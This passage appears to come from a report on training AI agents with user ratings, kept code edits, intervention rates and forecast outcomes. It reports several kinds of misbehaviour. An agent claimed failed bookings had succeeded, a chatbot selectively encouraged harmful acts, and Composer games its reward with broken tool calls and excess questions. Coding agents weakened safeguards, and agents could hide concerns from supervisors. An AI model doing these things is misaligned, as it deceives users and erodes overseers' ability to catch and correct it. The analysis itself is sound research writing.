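| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The 0.05 gap between the first ratings is well within chance variation for groups of this size. A developer with only those ratings would have considered the two chatbots equally good, although one left its users worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

The design of this study favoured hindsight, however. Each purchase had one clear requirement, and the researchers told buyers immediately whether the product met it. People who bought nothing received no new information, so they couldn't use their second rating to penalize a chatbot that had talked them out of a good purchase.

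### Work that the user can't check

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that training on user ratings can teach an agent to hide errors from users. They repeatedly collected conversations between an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and simulated users, and trained the model towards the replies with the best ratings and away from those with the worst. In one task, the user asked for a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that only the agent could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the agent mentioned the error. The agent learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to raise doubts about the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

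The researchers tried to prevent this by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The agent then stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to discourage people from making them. Checking the booking records would expose the lie but not the discouragement, because an agent that discourages a booking makes no claim that the records contradict.

This work is old by the standards of the field, and its users were language models that the researchers had instructed to react in certain ways. The study by Wen and colleagues from the same year used real people, whose approval of the model's answers rose after training while correctness barely changed. One of its reward models learned from Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two answers. After the model trained with that reward, people misjudged 48.2% of its answers to reading questions, up from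 40.8%. With a reward model designed for the task, their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing because the questions had only two options. Depending on the set-up, between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more errors after the model's training, so the effect didn't come from a few gullible participants. On the reading questions, people also endorsed more wrong answers with complete confidence, so a developer couldn't repair the ratings simply by keeping the confident ones.

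Wen and colleagues allowed only a few minutes for each judgement, and more time might have helped. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which experts judged their own work after finishing it. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task, and the developers logged their time. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

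The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers misjudged the direction of the effect even though they had worked both with and without AI and were not relying on a chatbot's claims about its own usefulness. This was probably because nobody can see how long the same task would have taken the other way. Economists and machine learning experts who forecast the result also predicted that AI would save time, and their forecasts were further off.

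The slowdown itself is probably out of date. METR (2026) started a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the original trial, and by 4% for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true gain is likely to be larger, since many developers refused to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer completed none of the tasks for which the trial forbade AI.

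Their reluctance may mean that the tools had become much more useful, or partly that people had come to prefer working with them. A satisfaction score can't separate these explanations, and the preference also damaged the experiment that could have. In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much more value they created with AI, which can differ from how much faster they worked. For example, a researcher may use AI to build a data dashboard that wouldn't have been worth building by hand. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, respondents reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, but these are also self-reports, so they don't settle which explanation is right.

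### Agreement that users enjoy

Users may also give bad advice a high rating because it supports what they already want to do, even when they could have recognized it as bad. In a simulation by Williams and colleagues, a therapy chatbot learned to encourage simulated users who said they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, because those users gave good ratings for encouragement.

Most real users wouldn't respond like that, so the researchers repeated the training with a mixed population in which only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from details about their character and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Spot checks could easily miss this, because a random sample of 100 conversations would contain two susceptible users on average and would have a 13% chance of containing none. Standard tests for sycophancy and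 toxicity also failed to distinguish this chatbot from the original model. Adding safety examples to the training data improved scores on the safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data.

Evidence from real conversations supports the same conclusion, though less dramatically. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied whether conversations with Anthropic's Claude could *disempower* users, defined as leaving them with inaccurate beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. A Claude model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. According to Anthropic's summary, it rated about one conversation in 1,300 as having severe potential for distorting beliefs, one in 2,100 for distorting value judgements, and one in 6,000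 for distorting actions.

The researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. When there were signs that the harm had actually occurred, the ratings varied with the type of harm. They were well below average if, for example, a user had sent a partner a message written by Claude and then felt it wasn't their own, but stayed above average if a user had come to believe something false, such as a conspiracy theory.

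The drop in ratings after a distorted action partly results from the method, because the classifier often recognized such cases by the user's expressions of regret. People also choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more balanced reply. The high ratings from users with new false beliefs are more informative. These misled users had no reason to complain, because they thought the conversation had shown them the truth.

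A company can train a model on scores from a preference model instead of raw user ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts meant to provoke disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies were disempowering about as often as the replies in general, so the preference model didn't favour disempowering replies, as users apparently did, but it didn't reduce them either.

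### What a thumbs-up responds to

*CharacterFlywheel*, a 2026 account of chat models improved on feedback from a live product, shows why developers may keep ratings at arm's length. Its developers trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. In a small study, these predictions ranked versions of the chatbot much as the usual preference model did. As *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports, though, they were unsuitable as a direct reward because of several biases:

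- Users rarely reward a clarifying question, even a useful one. They wait for the concrete answer, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions.
- Users often click at the end of a conversation, where people exchange thanks and good wishes, so the predictions favoured flattery.
- The balance of good and bad ratings differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model can therefore predict ratings by recognizing the type of request, without assessing the answer.
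- A user who was already pleased or annoyed by earlier replies carries that mood into the next rating.

User ratings can favor the worse agent even when the user is neither deceived nor vain. An agent that asks which of two customers to refund will get fewer thumbs-up ratings than one that guesses, as long as the user doesn't find out about the wrong guesses.

After a failed experiment, the developers kept the predicted ratings only as one of the scores used to rank several answers written by the chatbot. The predictions are still biased, but they do less damage because other scores also affect the ranking, and the ranking can only select from answers the chatbot already produces.

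### Where the user is the right judge

For some qualities, no later outcome could overrule the user. If a reader finds an explanation confusing, it has failed that reader, whatever an expert thinks of it. The same is true of a letter in the wrong tone or a picture that isn't what the customer had in mind. The user's rating is better evidence of these qualities than an outside panel or a database would be. Ratings are also quick and plentiful, so they can reveal a broken feature within hours. OpenAI still considers them often useful, and notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That seems right, since a user may be satisfied only because they missed a fault, but a dissatisfied user has often noticed a specific one.

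Sycophancy is partly a matter of tone, and users in the trial of the GPT-4o update apparently liked it. But a person may enjoy praise in a single comparison and find it tiresome or worrying after a week. OpenAI responded with a plan to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities, since no single default could suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. Personal settings help because people want different things, which an average rating hides. But if a model learns each user's preferences from ratings, the process that makes it brief with one person and chatty with another can also train it to flatter users who rate flattery highly. Letting users state their preferences in advance is safer, because training then rewards the model less for changing them.

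One can also fairly object to calling a popular answer disempowering, because some people sincerely want to be told what to do. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer. An outside judge who marks such answers as failures is replacing the user's view of a good life with their own. The objection is much weaker when the user asked a factual question, or asked the agent to book a flight and it didn't.

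### When a later rating would help

Asking users for another rating later works if they have discovered the result by then and can connect it with the agent's work. A traveller with a false booking will find out at the airport at the latest, and a buyer will notice that the television has the wrong resolution. For tone, a rating after a month of use is a better measure of what the user wants than an immediate one.

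Asking users for a rating later doesn't help if they never learn the result. A user whom an agent talks out of a good trip never finds out what the trip would have been like. A programmer may be happy for years with code that contains an undiscovered security hole. The developers in METR's study gave their estimate after finishing the work and were still wrong, and only random assignment and time records revealed the error. False beliefs are an even harder problem because they also affect how a person interprets later events. A user whom a chatbot has convinced of a conspiracy may see confirmation everywhere and rate the conversation more highly a month later.

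Later ratings can also mislead because only some users give them. Suppose an agent serves 60 of its 100 users well and misleads the other 40. A month later, half of the well-served users answer a survey, but only a tenth of the misled users do, because most have left. The developer gets 30 good ratings and four bad ones, an approval rate of 88%, though the agent served only 60% of its users well. If the misled users are angry and more likely to answer than the others, the approval rate will be too low instead. Developers can avoid relying on survey answers by recording what users do afterwards, such as whether a programmer keeps an edit, but users may also keep work that is wrong.

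## Edits that users keep: live training at Cursor

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, trains its models on what programmers do with the code the models write. It first tried this with the quickest reaction, whether a programmer accepts a suggestion.

### When an autocomplete model should stay silent

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next change, which the editor displays and the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Tab completes code rather than carrying out tasks, so it isn't an agent, but its reward is simple enough to work through in full. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how the company trained the model in 2025 on accepted and rejected suggestions. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so labels are plentiful.

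Unwanted suggestions distract people, and sometimes no model could predict from the code so far what the programmer will do next. A model rewarded only for acceptances would still suggest something every time, because rejected suggestions would carry no penalty. GitHub's Copilot used a separate filter to skip any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead built the decision of whether to suggest anything into Tab's reward.

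Suppose the company wants Tab to show a suggestion only if users have at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 60% chance of being accepted earns 0.35 on average, so the model does better by showing it than by staying silent, whereas showing one with a 10% chance loses 0.15 on average. For any other threshold *t*, the rewards can be set to 1 − *t* for an accepted suggestion and −*t* for a rejected one. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and whether the model can jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more. If the reward ignored size, a model could presumably score well by suggesting little more than closing brackets.

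The drawback is that a withheld suggestion gets no label. If Tab wrongly learns to withhold suggestions in some situation, it will collect no acceptances there to correct the mistake unless random variation in its output produces a suggestion.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both models had the same number of opportunities, users accepted almost the same number of suggestions as before, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 303 of 790 from the new one, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487. The gain was therefore fewer interruptions, which the reward was designed to encourage. These figures don't measure whether the accepted code was any better, since people usually press Tab before they run anything.

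RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an outside attempt to reproduce the method with an open-source editor plugin. The plugin recorded a rejection if the user didn't press Tab within ten seconds, so a programmer who paused to think would have produced a negative label. The team didn't have enough real users, so it had a language model score the suggestions. On those scores, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10 and overtook a 32-billion-parameter model from the same series. That is a good result for the training software, but it is little evidence of whether programmers would accept the suggestions.

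### A new version every five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads and edits files and runs commands. Its main training takes place in simulated Cursor sessions, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The model makes several attempts at each task and gets rewards for correct, concise code that follows good engineering practice. Cursor can simulate the computer in these sessions quite faithfully, but the person who oversees the agent is much harder to simulate.

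In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company also trains on real sessions:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (words and word fragments) from these interactions.
2. Cursor's software converts the responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust the model and updates it.
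4. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites to check that it hasn't become significantly worse. One of them, CursorBench, consists of tasks from its own engineers' sessions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users, whose responses feed the next cycle.

The cycle takes about five hours, compared with 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab. Speed matters because rewards describe the model that earned them. Tab's training relies on a standard result called the policy gradient theorem:

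∇*R* = average of *r*(*s*, *a*) ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*).

*R* is the average reward, *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is what the model does, *r* is the reward for doing it, and *π* is the probability that the model does it. ∇ is the direction in which to change the model's internal numbers. The formula holds only if the averaged actions come from the model being trained. After an update, the company has only the previous model's actions until it releases the new model.

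Suppose Composer writes 40-line edits but users prefer 20 lines. Their reactions favour shorter edits, and an update cuts the length to 20. A second update on the same data could cut it to 10, because the old data still favours shorter edits. Jackson and colleagues give this kind of overshoot as a reason to train on data from the current model. Even then, the rewards are noisy, and the company needs large batches to make progress. One cause may be that, as RLinf points out, each live request usually gets one response and one reaction, so the system can't compare several attempts at the same request as it does in simulation.

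Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by comparing versions on live users. Edits persisted in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no baseline rates, sample sizes or error margins. The first two measures also seem close to the rewards used in training, so the trial has a similar weakness to OpenAI's trial of the withdrawn GPT-4o update. The faster responses may explain some of the fall in dissatisfied follow-ups. The results also omit the number of edits, and a model can raise the share that persists by avoiding risky edits, as Composer had learned to do at one point in its training.

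### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Attempts with broken calls therefore never received a negative reward, and Composer learned to produce them on tasks where it was likely to fail.

The incentive is the same one that keeps Tab silent. If success earns 1 and failure −1, a task with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.6, and a broken call raises that to zero. The training data never included examples with broken calls, so training didn't reward those calls directly. Presumably they became more common because each failure with a valid call made valid calls less likely on hard tasks, while nothing made broken ones less likely.

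Discarding these cases can also make the agent seem better than it is. If 60 of 100 attempts succeed and 30 of the 40 failures drop out of the data, the measured success rate is 60 out of 70, or 86%, instead of 60%. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples.

The other hack was subtler because it involved a behaviour Cursor often wants, which is asking a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. A quirk in the reward function meant that this incentive never reversed, even once the model was asking too often. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward until the behaviour stabilized.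 Jackson and colleagues don't describe the quirk or the new formula.

A reward of zero for suggesting nothing works for Tab because the programmer can just keep typing, but a person who has asked Composer to fix a bug still needs the fix. *CharacterFlywheel* found the opposite bias in chatbot ratings, where users rarely rewarded a clarifying question even when it was useful. A developer could avoid both errors by scoring the whole exchange, giving a question credit if it leads to an edit the user keeps and subtracting some for the delay.

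Ordinary tests may miss this kind of problem. One of the tests for Composer 2 looks for over-eager editing by checking whether the model leaves the code alone when the user has only asked a question. A model that had nearly stopped editing would pass it easily.

### Whether users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since a flaw anywhere between data collection and the reward can become a way to score higher. But they argue that live training also makes hacks harder to sustain. In simulation, they write, a cheating model "simply posts a higher score", whereas real users trying to get something done are less forgiving. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it "by definition" improves the model.

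That last statement is true, but the reward may not capture what users want. In both of Cursor's examples, it didn't. Cursor noticed the clarifying questions because it was monitoring how often Composer edited, and in its post it doesn't credit user complaints with exposing either hack. If Cursor discarded the user's reaction along with the broken tool call, that reaction couldn't have corrected the model.

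Simulated training also has more protection against hacks than the comparison implies. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature that had been removed from a program. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor found these workarounds with AI monitoring tools, so it caught hacks in both live and simulated training by watching what the model did as well as its score.

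Unlike a simulation, users react to problems that nobody thought to test for. An agent that kept asking questions would annoy them, and eventually they would complain or leave. Users are much less help with faults that look like success. If Composer suppresses an error message without fixing the cause, the user may keep the edit and thank it. The agent that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings learned to hide booking errors for much the same reason. Cursor's argument is therefore reasonable for hacks that users can see, but weak for hacks they can't.

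### What a kept edit can establish

A kept edit is better evidence than a thumbs-up because the user has to use the code and usually has a reason to change it if it doesn't work. But the user also asked for the edit and has seen the agent's explanation of it, so their decision to keep it is less independent than an outside maintainer's decision.

An edit can stay in place because it is correct, but also because the user hasn't noticed a fault, doesn't think the fault is worth the time to fix, or has abandoned the project. Users may also remove edits that were useful. For example, a programmer may ask for extra log messages to track down a bug, then delete them after finding it.

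Suppose 60% of Composer's edits are correct, and users keep 90% of the correct ones and 65% of the faulty ones. They then keep 80% overall, and the signal's *J* is 0.25. If Cursor's 2.28% is a relative increase, the share kept rises to about 81.8%. If those two rates stayed the same, correct edits would have risen from 60% to about 67%, a large improvement. But the share kept would also rise to 81.8% if the agent were no more accurate and users kept about 70% of its faulty edits instead of 65%. Persistence alone can't distinguish these two cases, but Cursor could do so by having engineers review a random sample of kept edits from each version without knowing which version wrote them.

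Time is the other limit. Cursor also uses "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's proposed code that remains after fixed intervals, to compare versions of the software around the model. Longer intervals would catch more faults, but the live training loop can't wait for them because most of its feedback arrives within an hour of an edit. A bug found after a week could come from a model more than 30 versions old. Later repairs to merged code are rare and take weeks to collect, but they provide information about such faults that an hour of persistence can't.

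Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations or kinds of work. Labels from one team should be more consistent, since its members share conventions. But a model trained on those labels would also learn the team's bad habits. For example, if nobody on the team checks for security holes, the team will keep code that has them.

### Fewer labels from longer tasks

Cursor expects agents to work in the background for longer, returning to the user every few hours or less often. Jackson and colleagues predict that feedback will then be less frequent but "crisper", because the user will judge a complete outcome rather than a single edit.

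Getting feedback every four hours instead of every 15 minutes would cut the number of labels by a factor of 16. The number of labels needed to detect an improvement grows roughly as 1/*J*², so *J* would have to quadruple to compensate. In the example, it would have to rise from 0.25 to 1, which is a perfect signal. Users who run several agents at once would restore some of the lost labels but have less time to examine each result.

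The labels may not be much clearer, either. A user can try out a finished feature and see whether it works, which is hard to do with one edit out of ten. But reading several thousand changed lines is harder than reading 20, so the user's verdict may become more reliable about whether the program runs and less reliable about how well the agent wrote it.

A single judgment on four hours of work also doesn't identify where the agent went wrong. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor notes that one failed tool call among hundreds has very little effect on the final reward. To address this, Cursor inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. The hint makes the right call more likely, and Cursor then trains the model to behave the same way without it. This works for mistakes that a person or program can locate, but a user who finds the finished feature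 slow may not know which of the agent's decisions caused this.

### Work that nobody interrupted

For long tasks, another possible label is the absence of any correction from the user. OpenAI uses a similar label to measure how well agents do its own research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, groups tasks by how long they would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how many of these tasks the agents completed without human intervention.

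| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, it was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise could reflect better choice of tasks as well as better agents.

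The estimates combine two labels, since the agent must succeed without anyone stepping in. An earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration*, explains how OpenAI judged success at that time. An AI classifier looked for the true outcome of each task, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome remained uncertain. If most of those were failures, the published rates were too high. Cursor similarly discarded broken tool calls early on, but OpenAI presents its figures as a measurement, not a reward, so the agents had no chance to learn to produce uncertain outcomes.

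An agent can still succeed at a task when a person intervenes. The description of Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gets this wrong when it turns the 25% into a claim that agents "fail 75%" of such coding tasks. According to the September report, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. If that was still true in October, the 35% completed without help would imply a total success rate above 70%. OpenAI changed its method between the reports, so this is only a rough illustration of how far the success rate can exceed the unaided rate.

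People may also not intervene because they aren't paying attention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of the researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. Someone who supervises four agents will probably interrupt each one less often than someone who watches only one. Requiring the task to succeed limits this effect only as far as the classifier can recognize poor work. The researchers still complained of "AI slop" and criticized the agents' research judgement.

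Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task if it does the larger part of it from general instructions while a person supervises. A person can still step in, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so the two companies' percentages aren't comparable.

Penalizing interventions in training would be risky. Researchers may interrupt an agent because they have had a better idea, or to stop it from doing damage. OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, and a person ought to step in when that happens. An agent rewarded for uninterrupted runs could learn to stop asking permission and to leave anything worrying out of its progress reports. Composer asked too many questions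 because asking carried no penalty, but a reward for uninterrupted runs would penalize every question that brings a person back into the task.

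## Forecasts scored when events resolve

The outcome of a forecast is a clearer label than the fact that nobody interrupted an agent's work. If an agent gives a 20% chance that tomorrow's high in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F, a thermometer reading determines the answer within a day, however well the agent argued. Forecasters say that a question *resolves* when its answer becomes official. The label comes from outside the agent and arrives after the forecast is made. The agent usually can't affect it, though a widely read forecast that a bank will fail could help cause the failure.

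### Why honest probabilities score best

The usual measure is the *Brier score*, (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the agent reports a probability *r*. Its expected score is

0.7(1 − *r*)² + 0.3*r*² = 0.21 + (*r* − 0.7)².

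The last term disappears only when *r* is 0.7, so honesty gives the best expected score. Reporting 90% raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.25, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.30. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if only an honest forecast gets the best expected score. Some reasonable-looking rules are not strictly proper. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the expected penalty would be 0.7 − 0.4*r*, which is lowest at 100%, and a model trained on it would learn to exaggerate. The *log score*, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, is also strictly proper but has no limit on the penalty for a confident mistake.

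A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Xu (2026) points out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that a single 70% forecast can't be calibrated or uncalibrated, because about 30% of such events should fail to happen. Researchers therefore group many forecasts by stated probability and compare each group's average forecast with the share of its events that happened. The average gap is the *calibration error*.

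Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. Suppose it rains on 10% of days in one half of the year and 50% in the other. Someone who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21. Someone who says 10% in the dry half and 50% in the wet half is equally well calibrated but has a lower, and so better, score of 0.17.

### Replaying events that have already happened

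According to *OpenForecaster*, a project that trains models on forecasting questions, waiting for future events would delay any useful signal by at least weeks. Developers can avoid the wait by asking a model to forecast past events that happened after its training data end. An election from last spring may be recent enough. The developer picks a date before the election, gives the model only documents from before that date, and scores the forecast at once.

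This works only if no later information reaches the model, and there are several ways for it to leak in:

- *The model's own knowledge.* A model may have read about the result during training, so developers use questions that resolve after its training data end.
- *Search results.* A website may give the wrong date for an article or update an old page. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, used three filters. The first blocked prediction markets, where people bet on events, and copies of those sites. The second removed results and lines of text from after the forecast date. In the third, a Claude model read whatever remained and dropped anything that gave the answer away. *Curating the Future* describes a simpler defence, which is to let the model search only a stored collection of news.
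- *The choice of questions.* "Will X happen before December?" can resolve early only if X happens. If a developer collects resolved questions in June, every question of this type in the collection has the answer yes.
- *Repetition.* A model that sees a question again after learning the answer can simply memorize it.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, took precautions against all four. They trained on each question once, in date order, and made all test forecasts after the last training outcome. They tested only on questions whose original closing dates had passed, and used OpenAI's o3 model to check the news given with each question for leaks.

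They trained a 14-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and about 100,000 generated by software. For each question, the model read news headlines and gave a probability, and its reward was the negative Brier score. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on 5,120 generated questions with the log score as the reward. They tested it on 500 more generated questions and 293 that people wrote for Metaculus, a forecasting platform.

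| Test questions | Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,265 from Polymarket | 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| | After training, seven runs combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| | OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| | Market price | 0.151 | 0.043 |
| 293 from Metaculus | Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| | After training | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| | Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 |
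| 500 generated | Qwen3-32B before training | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| | After training | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| | Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.226 | 0.170 |

Training on outcomes clearly helped in both studies. Qwen3-32B's Brier score on the Metaculus questions improved by 27%, although before training the model had scored barely better than it would have by answering 50% every time. The 14-billion-parameter model ended up better than o1, then a leading model, but still much worse than the market.

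The 2025 study also simulated trading by buying one share per test question, on whichever side was underpriced according to the model's forecast, and adding a cent for costs. The trained model's forecasts made $52 on purchases of $433, while o1's made $39. A forecaster can make money this way and still be less accurate than the market. If the price implies 50%, the true chance is 60% and the forecast is 80%, the forecast is further off than the price but still leads to buying the underpriced side. Nearly all the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%. With only one share per question, the simulation doesn't show how much anyone could have bet before moving the price.

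### Agents that find their own evidence

The models in these two studies received their documents in advance, so training couldn't improve how they searched. Afifi and colleagues let an agent choose its own searches and pages during training. They trained a Qwen3.5 model on 2,113 Polymarket questions and tested it on 265 others, with the market price hidden. It scored 0.254 (lower is better), compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, and beat three other commercial models by more. But answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, better than all five models. The test excluded questions on which the market was nearly certain, which made it hard, but the market price still scored about 0.19.

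The gains were clearer in calibration error, which fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and in the share of questions the agent answered, which rose from 79% to nearly 100%. The agent also made fewer search attempts per question, down from 3.8 to 2.25. Afifi and colleagues describe this as discipline, since the agent stopped repeating searches that had returned nothing. It could also be a habit that suits the replay better than real use, because searching is less useful when filters remove many results than it is on the open web.

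### Waiting for the answer

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, trained agents on events that hadn't happened yet. Their system runs on a daily cycle:

1. Software collects upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions. Filters remove unsuitable ones, and the system keeps 500 that cover a balanced range of subjects.
2. At 8 p.m. the agent makes four attempts at each question. It must search the web at least once before giving a probability. The system stores the whole attempt, including the searches, the reasoning and the forecast.
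3. At 8:30 p.m. the next day, the system looks up the answers.
4. It calculates a reward for each stored attempt, which is the negative Brier score, or −1 if the agent gave no valid probability.
5. It updates the model from the completed records.

The answers don't exist when the forecasts are made, so they can't leak, and this method needs none of the filters that replay does. The delay does little harm to training because the stored record contains everything the update needs. On this schedule, the next day's forecasts are due half an hour before the current day's answers arrive, so the model is only one update newer than the version that made the forecasts being scored.

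Han and colleagues trained three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days. They tested each original model and its saved version from each day on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose from day to day, and Brier scores and calibration also improved. All three models also got better at multiple-choice and numerical questions, which they hadn't trained on, and sometimes beat GPT-5.4 with web search. The study had no comparison group that trained on replayed questions, so it doesn't show that waiting for events to resolve teaches a model anything extra.

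About 36% of the 500 questions had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time, which left roughly 320 usable ones. The system discarded the unanswered questions, though some would have had an answer a day or two later. Statistical methods can correct for outcomes that are not yet known, but FutureWorld doesn't use them. Unlike Composer, which created gaps through its broken tool calls, the agent can't cause these gaps, but events that organizers postpone or websites report late will be missing from its training.

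FutureWorld doesn't block prediction markets, so an agent with live search can also look up the market price instead of making its own forecast. When Afifi and colleagues showed models the market price, all of them scored close to the market and none reliably beat it. Copying the price is sensible if the user only wants a good forecast, but an agent that learns to do this may be little help with questions that have no market.

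### What a single outcome teaches

The recorded outcome is usually correct, so the label has few of the errors a model judge makes. But it is a poor measure of a single forecast, because an agent that correctly gives an event an 80% chance will still look wrong one time in five.

A poorly reasoned forecast can also score well by luck. Afifi and colleagues reproduce an agent's attempt to forecast whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The leak filter rejected pages that the agent tried to open, so it fell back on old articles and reasoned as if the 2024 election were still to come. It answered 20%, the question resolved no, and it received an excellent Brier score of 0.04. A better-informed agent that answered 40% would have received a worse score of 0.16. Xu warns that rewarding a model for one realized outcome can teach it reasoning that merely justifies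 what happened.

To see the effect on training, suppose a model makes four attempts at a question about an event with a 70% chance of happening. The table gives each attempt's advantage, which is divided by the spread of rewards only in the last column.

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average over many such events | Average when also divided by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
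| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

On any single question, training rewards the most extreme forecast in the direction of what happened. If similar events happen 70% of the time, a forecast of 70% scores best only when scores are averaged over many such questions.

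Dividing by the spread causes trouble here because it shrinks the large penalties for confident mistakes more than the small gains from confident successes, so the 90% forecast comes out ahead in the last column. With this step, 39.3% of forecasts by the 14-billion-parameter model in the 2025 study were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without it, 7.9% were that extreme, although some answers turned into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the division can also distort forecasts with more than two possible outcomes. In its experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy could miss the problem.

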